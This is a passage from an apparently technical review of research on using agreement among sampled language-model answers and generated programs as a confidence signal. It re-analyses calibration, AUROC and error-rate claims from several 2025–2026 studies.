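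| Model | Mean agreement share, GPQA | Voted answers right, GPQA | Voted answers wrong at agreement of 0.8 or more, GPQA | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| mini | 0.80–0.83 | 51–52% | 36–43% | 0.26–0.35 | 0.52–0.59 |
| mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

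The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in every condition on both benchmarks, from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement does carry some information. Ding calls the correlations weak. That is fair for GPQA but harsh for AIME, because a rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome can't reach 1 unless many scores tie. For a correlation ρ and a fraction p of right answers, the AUROC is at most

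½ + ρ/√(12p(1 − p))

and equals this when no scores tie. The GPQA correlations correspond to AUROCs of at most 0.62 to 0.72, and those on AIME to at most 0.74 to 0.87. Mini's agreement share may therefore rank a right AIME answer above a wrong one more than eight times in ten.

The result for gpt-4.1 is the most worrying. Its agreement share was at least 0.8 in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those voted answers were wrong (95% confidence interval: 40% to 56%). The calibration error was 0.41, equal to the gap between its mean agreement of 0.89 and its accuracy of 0.48, as happens when a score is too high at every level. Relabelling the scores could correct the overconfidence, but not the poor ranking.

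Ding calls gpt-4.1 the "frontier" model, but it dates from April 2025, and the main audit includes no reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Many of gpt-4.1's confident errors recurred across runners. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every runner who tried the question got at least 80% agreement while no more than 30% of the samples were right. On 50% of the questions, at least one runner got this result. Each question had only 2.5 runners on average, but their prompts differed, so the wording of a single prompt doesn't explain all the errors.

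The runners hadn't recorded the exact version of each model, so Ding repeated the comparison of mini and gpt-4.1 with fixed versions, a single prompt, 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples each. Mean agreement was again higher for gpt-4.1, at 0.89 against 0.82, while both models got 48% of the questions right. The rank correlations were 0.35 and 0.41, too close to tell apart with only 48 questions. The finding that gpt-4.1 has higher agreement without higher accuracy is therefore better supported than the claim that its agreement ranks answers less well.

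### Reasoning prompts, option order and Claude models

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the fraction of mini's samples that were right by about seven percentage points on both benchmarks. Its effect on agreement as a confidence signal is less certain. The rank correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, but the confidence interval for the change runs from −0.03 to 0.27, and the correlation barely moved on AIME. Even so, the share of high-agreement GPQA answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%. That fall would matter to a user with a fixed agreement threshold, whether it came from a better confidence signal or only from a more accurate model.

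Samples may agree on multiple-choice questions partly because the model prefers certain option letters, since the options normally appear in the same order for every sample. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose D in only about 15% to 16% of majority answers, compared with 25% for an even split.

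Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and gpt-4.1's from 46% to 39%. A fixed preference for some letters doesn't easily explain the drops, because the right answers were evenly spread over the four letters before the random shuffling and should have stayed roughly even after it. With 48 questions the confidence intervals overlap, and Ding calls the drops only suggestive. The instability of the chosen content is the more useful finding. Shuffling the options afresh for every sample would turn agreement that depends on position into visible disagreement.

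Ding also ran a smaller check on three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, drawing ten samples per question from each model on 48 GPQA questions. These models reason internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer, and Ding couldn't control the temperature in this set-up, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for gpt-4.1. Opus had the highest mean agreement, 0.94, but got 58% of the questions right, compared with 63% for Sonnet. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. The rank correlation was 0.74 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Opus, though the confidence intervals overlap.

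Some of the Claude models' mistakes matched gpt-4.1's. Of the 46 questions, Haiku and gpt-4.1 both got 15 wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those. Chance would produce about five matches, given how often each model picked each letter. Sonnet matched gpt-4.1 on ten of their 14 shared failures, also well above chance. Opus matched it on six of 12, which could be chance. All four models got six of the questions wrong. On one of those, every model answered D but the official answer is B, so the answer key may be wrong. Errors in the key would make confident mistakes look more common than they are.

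### Saving samples and choosing models

A user can also stop sampling once a clear consensus has formed. Ding simulated this with the stored answers and found that it used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and 82% fewer for mini with chain-of-thought prompting. The error rate of the voted answers over all conditions was 60.3%, the same as with all 50 samples. Early stopping uses agreement only to predict the result of the full vote, and agreement predicts this well whether or not the voted answer is right.

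Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and the system passes questions with low agreement to a more expensive one. The best cascade reached 36% accuracy, against 34% for passing on questions at random, 40% for always using mini and 33% for always using gpt-4.1. These figures appear to average GPQA and AIME. The cascade sent its hardest questions to a model that was no better at them, and the new answers had higher agreement. A perfect router would have reached 44%, only four points above mini alone. The failure was due as much to the choice of models as to the agreement share, and a cascade that ended in a clearly stronger model might do better.

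### Why a vote can hurt most questions and still raise the average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted how often a vote is less likely to be right than a single sample. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times each at temperature 0.7. The vote had a lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

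Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. In an invented set of ten questions, the right answer to six of them has probability 0.2 and loses every large vote, so voting lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on each. The right answer to the other four has probability 0.6 and wins every large vote, a gain of 40 points on each. Accuracy falls on 60% of the questions, but the average rises from 36% to 40%. In the real data, too, a few questions gained a great deal. The largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46 points respectively.

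The 56.6% of questions harmed by voting mostly reflects how hard GPQA is for a small model. A vote that is right 36.9% of the time is wrong on about 63% of questions, and it will do worse than a single sample on nearly all of those where the right answer sometimes appears. Users lose only the occasional lucky sample, which they couldn't have recognised as right anyway. The measurement is still solid, because Bahuguna used 47 questions to form the hypothesis, then fixed a prediction of at least 33% before analysing the other 151, where the rates were 60.3% and 65.6%.

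Bahuguna next tested using agreement to decide in advance which questions to vote on. The "agreement gate" drew eight samples. If at least 75% gave the same answer, it returned that answer, and otherwise it took a vote over 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as always voting over 64, and the gate used 63% and 71% as many samples, respectively. None of the 22 settings tried did noticeably better.

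The gate's design made any other result unlikely. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will nearly always return the same answer, and when they don't agree the gate takes that vote anyway. So the gate could save samples but could hardly rescue a question on which the model's favourite answer is wrong. A breakdown by agreement is better evidence about the score itself:

| Agreement share over all samples | Qwen's voted answers that were right | Llama's voted answers that were right |
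|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Qwen, high agreement raises the chance of a right answer to only about one in two, similar to gpt-4.1. For Llama, it makes no clear difference, but Llama's single samples were right only 27.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little knowledge for agreement to reflect.

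The first version of the paper attributed such failures solely to confidence not indicating correctness on these problems. Bahuguna has since withdrawn that explanation, which also covered a second gate. This gate used how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the whole response. Responses had an average of 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the gate's score mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

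A later experiment measured the model's confidence at the answer letter. Even in samples that contradicted the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next-best letter. Across all questions, right answers had slightly higher letter confidence than wrong ones, but among samples for the same question there was no detectable difference. Bahuguna infers that the answer is already fixed by the time the model writes the letter, and that the variation between samples comes from the earlier reasoning. This would explain why the letter's probability can't pick the right sample. The latest version of the paper offers no explanation for the agreement gate. It also marks three earlier verdicts on a method for choosing the number of samples as unsupported. Those verdicts held in only 8, 14 and 14 of 20 re-runs. Peer reviewers saw only the first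 version.

### Errors that one model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats across samples. When the model's greedy answer to a question was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called the error "self-consistent" only if a second model judged that all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, and "inconsistent" otherwise. A wrong answer that appears in 14 of the 15 samples counts as inconsistent, so the self-consistent group leaves out many errors that would still have a high agreement share.

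They applied the definition to nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models gave free-text answers to science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as model size increased, while repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger fraction of those mistakes come with full agreement. The result also depends on the temperature, which was low at 0.5. A higher setting would probably turn some repeated errors into inconsistent ones.

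The researchers then tested whether four kinds of detector could tell errors from right answers, using two test sets that differed only in the type of error they contained. The AUROC ranges below cover four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on SciQ and TriviaQA.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
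| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect errors from the model's internal activations.

Semantic entropy's AUROC fell below 0.5 largely because of how Tan and colleagues defined the errors. They selected errors on which every sample agreed, so these errors get almost the best possible score for consistency, while some right answers get a worse one. The declines of the other three detectors are more informative, because nothing in how those detectors work forces them to decline. The probe did best, but unlike voting, it needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

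Adding a probe of a second model that had read the same answer raised the AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This can work partly because Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error.

### Where agreement comes close to accuracy

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) report much more favourable results in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They tested nine openly available reasoning models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems, and six of those models on three sets of factual questions as well. This made 36 combinations of model and dataset, with 1,000 questions in each. For each question, they generated one response to score and 100 more for comparison. The score was the fraction of the 100 that gave the same final answer as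 the scored response.

The average calibration error was 0.090, and the average AUROC was 0.836. Calibration was best on mathematics, where the error was 0.037 and the models' average accuracy was about 84%. On the factual questions, the error was 0.144 and accuracy was about 50%. Zollo and colleagues also trained a confidence estimator on correct answers. Its calibration error on mathematics was slightly worse, at 0.038, and its overall AUROC was much lower, at 0.732.

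The score differs slightly from the agreement share of a vote because it rates a single response, which may not give the majority answer. If nine of ten samples answer 12 and one answers 15, voting returns 12 with a share of 0.9. The experiment might have scored the response that answered 15, which would get about 0.1. Such outliers are usually wrong and easy to rank low, so an AUROC of 0.836 for single responses probably overstates how well the share separates right and wrong votes.

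Drawing 100 samples for every question is expensive. The method that Zollo and colleagues propose, BASC, predicts the agreement share from a single response, and it learns to do so without any known answers:

1. For each of a few hundred practice questions, draw two responses and record 1 if their final answers match and 0 if they don't.
2. Give the first response a cheap preliminary score. This can be its average token probability, or the output of a simple model that has learned to predict matches from the language model's internal state.
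3. On practice questions that played no part in training the score, fit a step function from the score to the observed rate of matches. The function may only stay level or rise as the score increases.
4. In use, generate one response, compute its preliminary score, and read the confidence off the step function.

If the true agreement share is s, a match occurs with probability s. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but the match rate over many responses with similar scores estimates their average agreement share. If 63 of 100 such responses have a match, each gets a confidence of 0.63.

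With 800 practice responses in total, BASC had an average calibration error of 0.083, slightly lower than that of the full 100-sample score, but its AUROC was only 0.685. A version based on token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.069 and an AUROC of 0.647. Both versions lost most of the ranking ability, so a user who wanted to identify wrong answers would still have reason to draw repeated samples.

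Zollo and colleagues prove that, as the number of practice questions grows, BASC's confidence becomes calibrated to agreement. The proof can't extend to correctness. For the answers that receive a given confidence c,

|accuracy − c| ≤ |mean agreement − c| + |accuracy − mean agreement|

and more practice questions shrink only the first term on the right. The second term would be large for a model like gpt-4.1 on GPQA. As the researchers acknowledge, BASC inherits the failures of agreement wherever a model is consistently wrong.

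*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) also reports good calibration for ordinary voting. With ten samples per question, the agreement share had a calibration error of 0.076 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.044 on TriviaQA. The three models' voted answers were right on 53% to 77% of the MATH problems and 56% to 86% of the trivia questions, so near-perfect accuracy can't explain the low calibration errors.

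Their own method, Latent Self-Consistency, compares responses by meaning so that it can also handle long answers. It appends six trained "summary" tokens to each response, turns the model's internal representation of them into a vector, and returns the response whose vector is most similar to the others. On short answers, it chose a response from the majority group 97.8% of the time and was about as accurate as voting, but its calibration errors were higher than voting's, at 0.140 on MATH and 0.052 on TriviaQA. Voting therefore gives the better-calibrated score when software can extract and compare the final answers.

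### Comparison with stated confidence and P(True)

Asking a model how confident it is takes far fewer samples than voting. Ding compared the two approaches, along with P(True), on 50 GPQA questions answered by mini. The agreement share had a rank correlation of 0.31 with whether the majority answer was correct, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence had the lowest average risk along the risk–coverage curve, but software could extract a usable figure for only 39 of the 50 questions, and those may have been easier. Combining the three signals gave a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone, but didn't improve the ranking. All the confidence intervals are wide, and the experiment can't establish which score is best.

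The larger experiment by Zollo and colleagues provides stronger evidence for agreement. Stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.268 and an AUROC of 0.635, even though they used the most successful of ten prompts for eliciting it. The 100-sample score had an average calibration error of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.836. The main argument for stated confidence is that it needs one extra response instead of 100.

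In tests by Tan and colleagues, P(True) detected repeated errors better than semantic entropy in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, while semantic entropy was better at detecting other errors in all eight. Checking a unanimous answer with P(True) could therefore catch some errors that voting misses, but with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 it would still miss many.

### Why the tests disagree

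The studies differ in several ways at once, and none was designed to compare its results with those of the others. The next table lists the main figures. Accuracy is for voted answers, except in the rows from Zollo and colleagues, where it is for single responses. The AUROCs in those rows are averages for five Qwen models on each dataset.

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
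| Ding, gpt-4.1 on GPQA | 48% | 0.41 | at most 0.62 |
| Ding, mini with chain of thought on GPQA | 58% | 0.22 | at most 0.72 |
| Ding, gpt-4.1 on AIME | 17% | 0.30 | at most 0.74 |
| Zollo and colleagues, mathematics | about 84% | 0.037 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Zollo and colleagues, factual questions | about 50% | 0.144 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Oh and Lee, MATH | 53–77% | 0.076 | not reported |
| Oh and Lee, TriviaQA | 56–86% | 0.044 | not reported |

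Difficulty affects calibration but doesn't fully explain it. In the experiments by Zollo and colleagues, calibration was worse on the factual questions, where accuracy was lower. Mini got about half of the GPQA questions right, much like the models on the factual questions, yet its calibration error of 0.30 to 0.33 was about twice theirs.

Answer format is a plausible second cause. Wrong answers can scatter over many values when the model must produce a number or a name, but a question with four options has only three wrong answers. GPQA's wrong options are also written to be tempting. Ding's data fit this explanation, since the rank correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model and prompt, even though the models did worse on AIME. But the benchmarks also differ in subject, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Models can also repeat errors in an open format,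 as Tan and colleagues found on free-text questions.

The evidence on training is less clear. gpt-4.1 and Opus had higher agreement than some smaller models from the same families but were no more accurate. Ding suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The audit doesn't test this. Reasoning training might help, since models trained this way had low calibration errors in experiments by Zollo and colleagues, but those models weren't tested on GPQA. The Claude models, which reason internally, were tested on it, and 20% to 43% of their high-agreement answers were wrong.

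Bahuguna tried to extend the GPQA experiment to three reasoning models but couldn't on a small budget. One was unavailable from the hosting service. Another produced a final answer in only 65% of its responses, even with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The third never finished within 4,096 tokens and produced an answer 59% of the time within 8,192. Scoring only the finished responses would have favoured questions that need little reasoning, so there is no result for these models.

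Higher accuracy makes confident errors rarer, but they may not become a smaller share of all errors. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Xiang Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. The researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning, and 60% of all errors had a consistency of at least 0.8 across the wordings. That would be about six consistent errors in every 100 answers. Even if all 90 correct answers were also that consistent, about 6% of the high-consistency answers would be wrong.

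## Benchmark tests of behaviour clustering on generated programs

Researchers first grouped programs by behaviour to pick the best one, and only later treated a group's size as a measure of confidence. Three systems from 2022 are early examples. DeepMind's AlphaCode, built for programming contests, generated far more programs than it could submit. It ran them on inputs generated by a separate model, grouped those with matching outputs, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. MBR-Exec chose the program whose outputs agreed most with the others' outputs. CodeT asked the model for complete tests, including expected outputs, and grouped the programs that passed the same tests. It ranked the groups by the number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they passed. According to *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (2023), such grouping leaves fewer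 candidates to rank.

All three were built to choose a program, not to determine whether it was good enough to use. AlphaCode could also submit up to ten programs per problem, and the contest's judge rejected the wrong ones. A user without a judge also has to decide whether to use the chosen program.

### Functional clustering on two benchmarks

Ravuri and Amarasinghe used the share of programs in the largest cluster to decide when to abstain, and tested this on two sets of Python tasks. HumanEval has 164 short functions with hidden unit tests. LiveCodeBench has longer contest problems, and its programs must also finish within time and memory limits. For each LiveCodeBench task, they pooled 50 programs from GPT-4o with 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, while for HumanEval they used only programs from GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the test inputs for both benchmarks.

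The reported error rate of returned answers on LiveCodeBench fell from about 65% to 2%. The 65% is the error rate of one random program on every task, while the 2% excludes the nearly two-thirds of tasks that the system declined to answer. On all 219 tasks, a single program was right 34.0% of the time and a program from the largest cluster 49.3%, so clustering alone cut the error rate only from 66% to 51%. The rest of the reduction came from the threshold, which raised accuracy by having the system answer fewer tasks.

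The published coverage figures of 36.8% and 15.6% also exclude seven tasks that accept several valid outputs, which the method can't handle. Converting the percentages for the other 212 tasks into counts gives this comparison:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return one random program | 74 | 138 | 0 |
| Always return the largest cluster | 108 | 104 | 0 |
| Use the "2% error" threshold | 78 | 4 | 130 |
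| Use the "0% error" threshold | 33 | 0 | 179 |

The 2% threshold gives slightly more right answers than one random program and only four wrong ones. However, it withholds 30 right answers that the largest cluster would have given (second row).

Ravuri and Amarasinghe describe the 2% as a limit on the error rate among returned answers, but their counts fit only if it is a share of all tasks. Four wrong answers out of 82 returned is an error rate of 4.9%. When they removed ten tasks with one-line mistakes from a set of 200, the number of right answers above the threshold fell from 78 to 68. Removing failures shouldn't raise the error rate among returned answers. But with 190 tasks instead of 200, a limit of 2% of all tasks allows three errors instead of four, so the threshold had to rise.

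Excluding the seven tasks with several valid outputs also helped. With those tasks included, the same allowance yielded 68 right answers on the 219 tasks (31.1%). At least one of the seven had a wrong answer with high confidence, which used up part of the allowance. A user may not know in advance which tasks to exclude.

On HumanEval, a single program generated by GPT-4o was correct 84.9% of the time. With the 2% threshold, the system returned correct programs for 85.2% of tasks and wrong ones for four tasks. A single program would have been wrong on about 25 tasks, so here the method removed most errors while still returning about as many correct programs.

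### Thresholds fitted to the test tasks

Ravuri and Amarasinghe tuned each threshold until the error on the graded tasks met the limit of 0%, 1% or 2%, then reported coverage and error on those same tasks. A threshold with zero errors is easy to find this way, because it only has to be just above the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The number of right answers above that threshold is more informative. If the largest-cluster share were unrelated to correctness, one or two right answers would typically rank above the first wrong one. Here 33 did, so the share is useful for ranking programs. This is much weaker evidence of how the same threshold would perform on new tasks.

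The thresholds differ between benchmarks, although the paper calls the threshold "universal". Ravuri's (2025) master's thesis on the same experiments, *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, lists thresholds of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.57 for LiveCodeBench and 0.70, 0.76 and 0.84 for HumanEval. Someone who used the strictest LiveCodeBench threshold on HumanEval would accept programs scoring as low as 0.57, well below HumanEval's loosest threshold of 0.70.

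The mix of models probably explains part of this difference. GPT-4o wrote half of the LiveCodeBench programs, so a behaviour that only GPT-4o produced could not score above 0.5. Every cluster above 0.57 must therefore contain programs from both models. The zero-error result partly reflects agreement between two models, which is stronger evidence than agreement among programs from one model. Ravuri reports that using two models halved the remaining error at the same coverage.

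Zero errors in 33 answers is also weak evidence for a low error rate. If the true rate is r, the chance that 33 independent answers are all right is

(1 − r)³³

If the true error rate were 8.7%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no errors, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with any rate up to 8.7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require 299 returned answers without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At a coverage of 15.6%, that means about 1,900 tasks. The 8.7% limit is too favourable, because the calculation assumes that someone fixed the threshold before seeing the results. For the looser threshold, four errors in 82 answers give a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%, which depends on the same assumption.

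Ravuri and Amarasinghe also compared five models. They set each model's threshold so that the share of all tasks answered correctly matched the model's ordinary accuracy, then counted the wrong answers that remained. The last column below shows their figures converted to selective risk.

| Model | Right answers, share of all tasks | Wrong answers, share of all tasks | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
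| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.0% | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.7% | 12.3% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o makes only slightly fewer errors per answer returned than GPT-4.1, which answers nearly twice as many tasks. The paper names GPT-4o the clear winner based on its error rate over all tasks, which is less than half that of any GPT-4.1 model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano were probably tested on a different set of tasks, because no whole number of errors in 219 tasks gives their reported rate of 9.52%. The figures also imply an accuracy of 29.3% for an even pool of GPT-4o and Haiku, but the main experiment reports 34.0%.

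### Why the largest cluster was wrong

Ravuri and Amarasinghe read the programs for every task where the largest cluster failed and sorted the failures by cause. They published accuracies after removing each category, from which the number of failures in each can be calculated by subtraction. The last column gives the number of tasks where at least one of the 100 programs was correct.

| Cause of failure | Tasks | Tasks with a right program somewhere |
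|---|---|---|
| Several valid outputs | 7 | 0 |
| Missed constraint in the task description | 14 | 5 |
| Wrong algorithm | 17 | 6 |
| One-line mistake | 10 | 7 |
| Incomplete program | 12 | 3 |
| Right approach but too slow | 52 | 18 |

The categories add up to 112, but only 111 largest clusters were wrong. Judging by the accuracies, one task listed under one-line mistakes probably had a correct largest cluster. The zero in the first row is also odd, since a task with several valid outputs should be easier to get right. The grading may have compared programs with a single expected output, in which case some of those seven failures may have been correct programs.

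The researchers conclude that the mistakes which survive the threshold come from misread prompts and that random slips almost disappear. Missed constraints explain only 14 of the failures across all tasks, about one in eight, but the full table shows that they explain three of the four wrong answers above the 2% threshold. The fourth came from a wrong algorithm, such as taking the best-looking option at each step when the problem requires comparing whole sequences. A model can make that mistake even if it has read the prompt correctly. The next most confident failure, just below the threshold, was a one-line mistake. The claim that no random errors survive therefore depends on exactly where the threshold fell, in a sample with very few errors near it.

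On HumanEval, four wrong programs scored above the threshold. Ravuri and Amarasinghe added a clarifying sentence to each prompt, and the model then solved all four tasks with high confidence. They take this as evidence that the original descriptions were ambiguous. The descriptions were clumsy, but each already had an example that pointed to the right reading. One task asks for a function that builds an arithmetic expression from a list of operators and a list of numbers. Ravuri and Amarasinghe added an instruction to respect the order of operations, but the task's example, 2 + 3 × 4 − 5 = 9, already showed this, since working from left to right would give 15.

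Many prompts include an example with its correct output, and a system can run the largest cluster's program on that example, with little extra compute, before returning anything. If the wrong programs followed the readings that the new sentences rule out, this check would have exposed all four wrong programs. It would not catch a misreading that fits every example.

Ravuri proposes asking the user a clarifying question when the share is below the threshold, and reports that early prototypes cut abstentions on HumanEval by about a third with no increase in errors. This is a sensible way to recover coverage, but if the model confidently misreads a prompt, the share will be high and the user won't be asked.

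### Slow programs look correct on small inputs

Nearly half of the failures were programs that would have given the right answer if they had finished in time. Behaviour-based clustering rarely detects this fault when the test inputs are small. Suppose a task is to count the pairs of equal numbers in a list. A simple program compares every pair, so a list of 20 numbers takes 190 comparisons and a tiny fraction of a second. A contest's hidden tests might include a list of 200,000 numbers, which has about 20 billion pairs. At ten million comparisons a second, the program would need more than half an hour. A better program sorts the list first and finishes almost at once. The two programs give the same output on every short list, so they fall in the same cluster.

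Ravuri and Amarasinghe asked the language model to write out the test inputs as text, and such inputs tend to be short. A model could instead write a small script that generates a list of any length. Their procedure also returns any program from the winning cluster, so it may return a slow program when a fast one is available. On 18 of the 52 slow tasks, at least one of the 100 programs passed every test. Such a program would often be in the same cluster as the slow ones, so timing the cluster's members on a large input might have found it.

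The slow programs also raise a doubt about the reported error rates. After removing all the other failures, the researchers had 107 right answers and 52 slow ones, and at the zero-error threshold the system still returned all 107. Either every slow program scored below every right one, which is hard to believe, or the calculation didn't count slow programs as errors. In the second case, the system may have returned more than four programs that fail the benchmark. Ravuri and Amarasinghe say that their method targets correctness, not speed. They suggest asking the model for faster versions and accepting only those that match the original program's outputs. This works only if the original program is right, since a faster version that matches a wrong program's outputs is also wrong.

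### Disagreement as proof of an error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, start from disagreement instead of agreement. Their score, incoherence, is the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a randomly drawn input. If a task has one right output for each input, two programs that disagree can't both be right. So whenever a disagreement occurs, either the first program is wrong, or the second is, or both are. The chance of this is at most the sum of the two programs' chances of being wrong, which gives

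incoherence ≤ 2 × error, or error ≥ incoherence / 2

where error is the probability that one generated program gives the wrong output on a random input. An incoherence of 0.3 therefore guarantees an error of at least 0.15. There is no matching upper limit. If every program gives the same wrong output, incoherence is zero and the error is 1.

The ten median programs from earlier show how loose the bound can be. Suppose the lists [3, 1, 2] and [4, 1, 3, 2] are equally likely inputs.

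| Programs | Incoherence | Guaranteed minimum error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct, 3 lower-middle, 1 unsorted | 0.33 | 0.165 | 0.25 |
| 3 correct, 6 lower-middle, 1 unsorted | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The second group makes more errors and yet has the lower incoherence, because its most common behaviour is a wrong one.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems. For each task, they sampled ten programs at temperature 0.6, generated 1,000 inputs, and flagged the task if any compared pair of programs gave different outputs. Among tasks where at least one program made an error, this method flagged an average of 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, but the rate varied widely between models.

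| Model | Faulty tasks flagged, MBPP | Faulty tasks flagged, HumanEval | Mean error, HumanEval | Mean error when no disagreement appeared, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65% | 75% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 69% | 66% | 10.5% | 4.7% |

The expected error was three-quarters lower when DeepSeek R1's programs agreed. For Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, agreement lowered it only from 6.3% to 6.0%. Opus's programs rarely disagreed with one another, and the model repeated most of its errors. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because R1 was nearly as accurate as Opus on HumanEval and more accurate on MBPP.

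The claim of "no false positives" means that a flag proves the model sometimes gets the task wrong, but a flag doesn't identify the faulty program. If nine of ten programs are correct and the tenth fails on some inputs, a disagreement can flag the task, and a user who discards flagged tasks loses nine correct programs. The proof also requires valid inputs with a single correct output. If a task description doesn't define the median of an empty list, one program may return zero and another may stop with an error message without either being wrong.

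Sampling more programs per task caught more of the faulty tasks but cost more. With GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling two programs per task flagged 40% of the faulty tasks, ten flagged 72%, and 50 flagged 81%. The cost for the whole benchmark rose from about $9 with ten programs per task to $44 with 50. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 made the programs more varied, which increased the share flagged from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost.

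Valentin and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons would show that incoherence is low. By the same arithmetic as for the 33 error-free answers, 299 comparisons without a disagreement put incoherence below 1% at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to incoherence, and it requires a fresh pair of programs and a fresh input for each comparison, while the experiment reused ten programs per task.

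### Measuring how far programs disagree

The largest-cluster share ignores how different the clusters are. Suppose seven programs form one cluster and three form another. The share is 0.7 whether the two clusters differ on one input in ten or on all of them. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, take the distance into account. For clusters with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, their first score is

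Σ pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of clusters

where dᵢⱼ is the fraction of inputs on which clusters i and j differ, with reduced weights for some kinds of crash. In the example, the score is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 if the clusters differ on one input in ten, and 0.21 if they differ on all. A second version measures only the distance from the program that the user would receive.

The second version used ten programs and ten inputs for each LiveCodeBench task, and predicted whether the first program was right with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for four models. The AUROC was 0.825 for Claude Opus 4.5, even though that model solved 82.7% of the tasks at the first attempt. This is evidence that disagreement between programs still helps predict correctness for a much stronger model than those in the functional clustering experiments.

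In the same tests, incoherence had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.69. He and colleagues credit their score's advantage to measuring distance, where older scores record only agreement or disagreement. The definitions don't support that explanation. Incoherence as Valentin and colleagues define it already averages over inputs and, apart from the handling of crashes, is exactly twice the sum above, so the two should rank tasks identically. Yet for GPT-4o-mini the reported AUROCs are 0.83 for the sum and 0.53 for incoherence. The gap must come from the crashes, the inputs or the way He and colleagues ran the older method. Their results table also has identical figures for another baseline on two different models, which may be a copying error. The low AUROCs for incoherence need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

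### Which inputs reveal a difference

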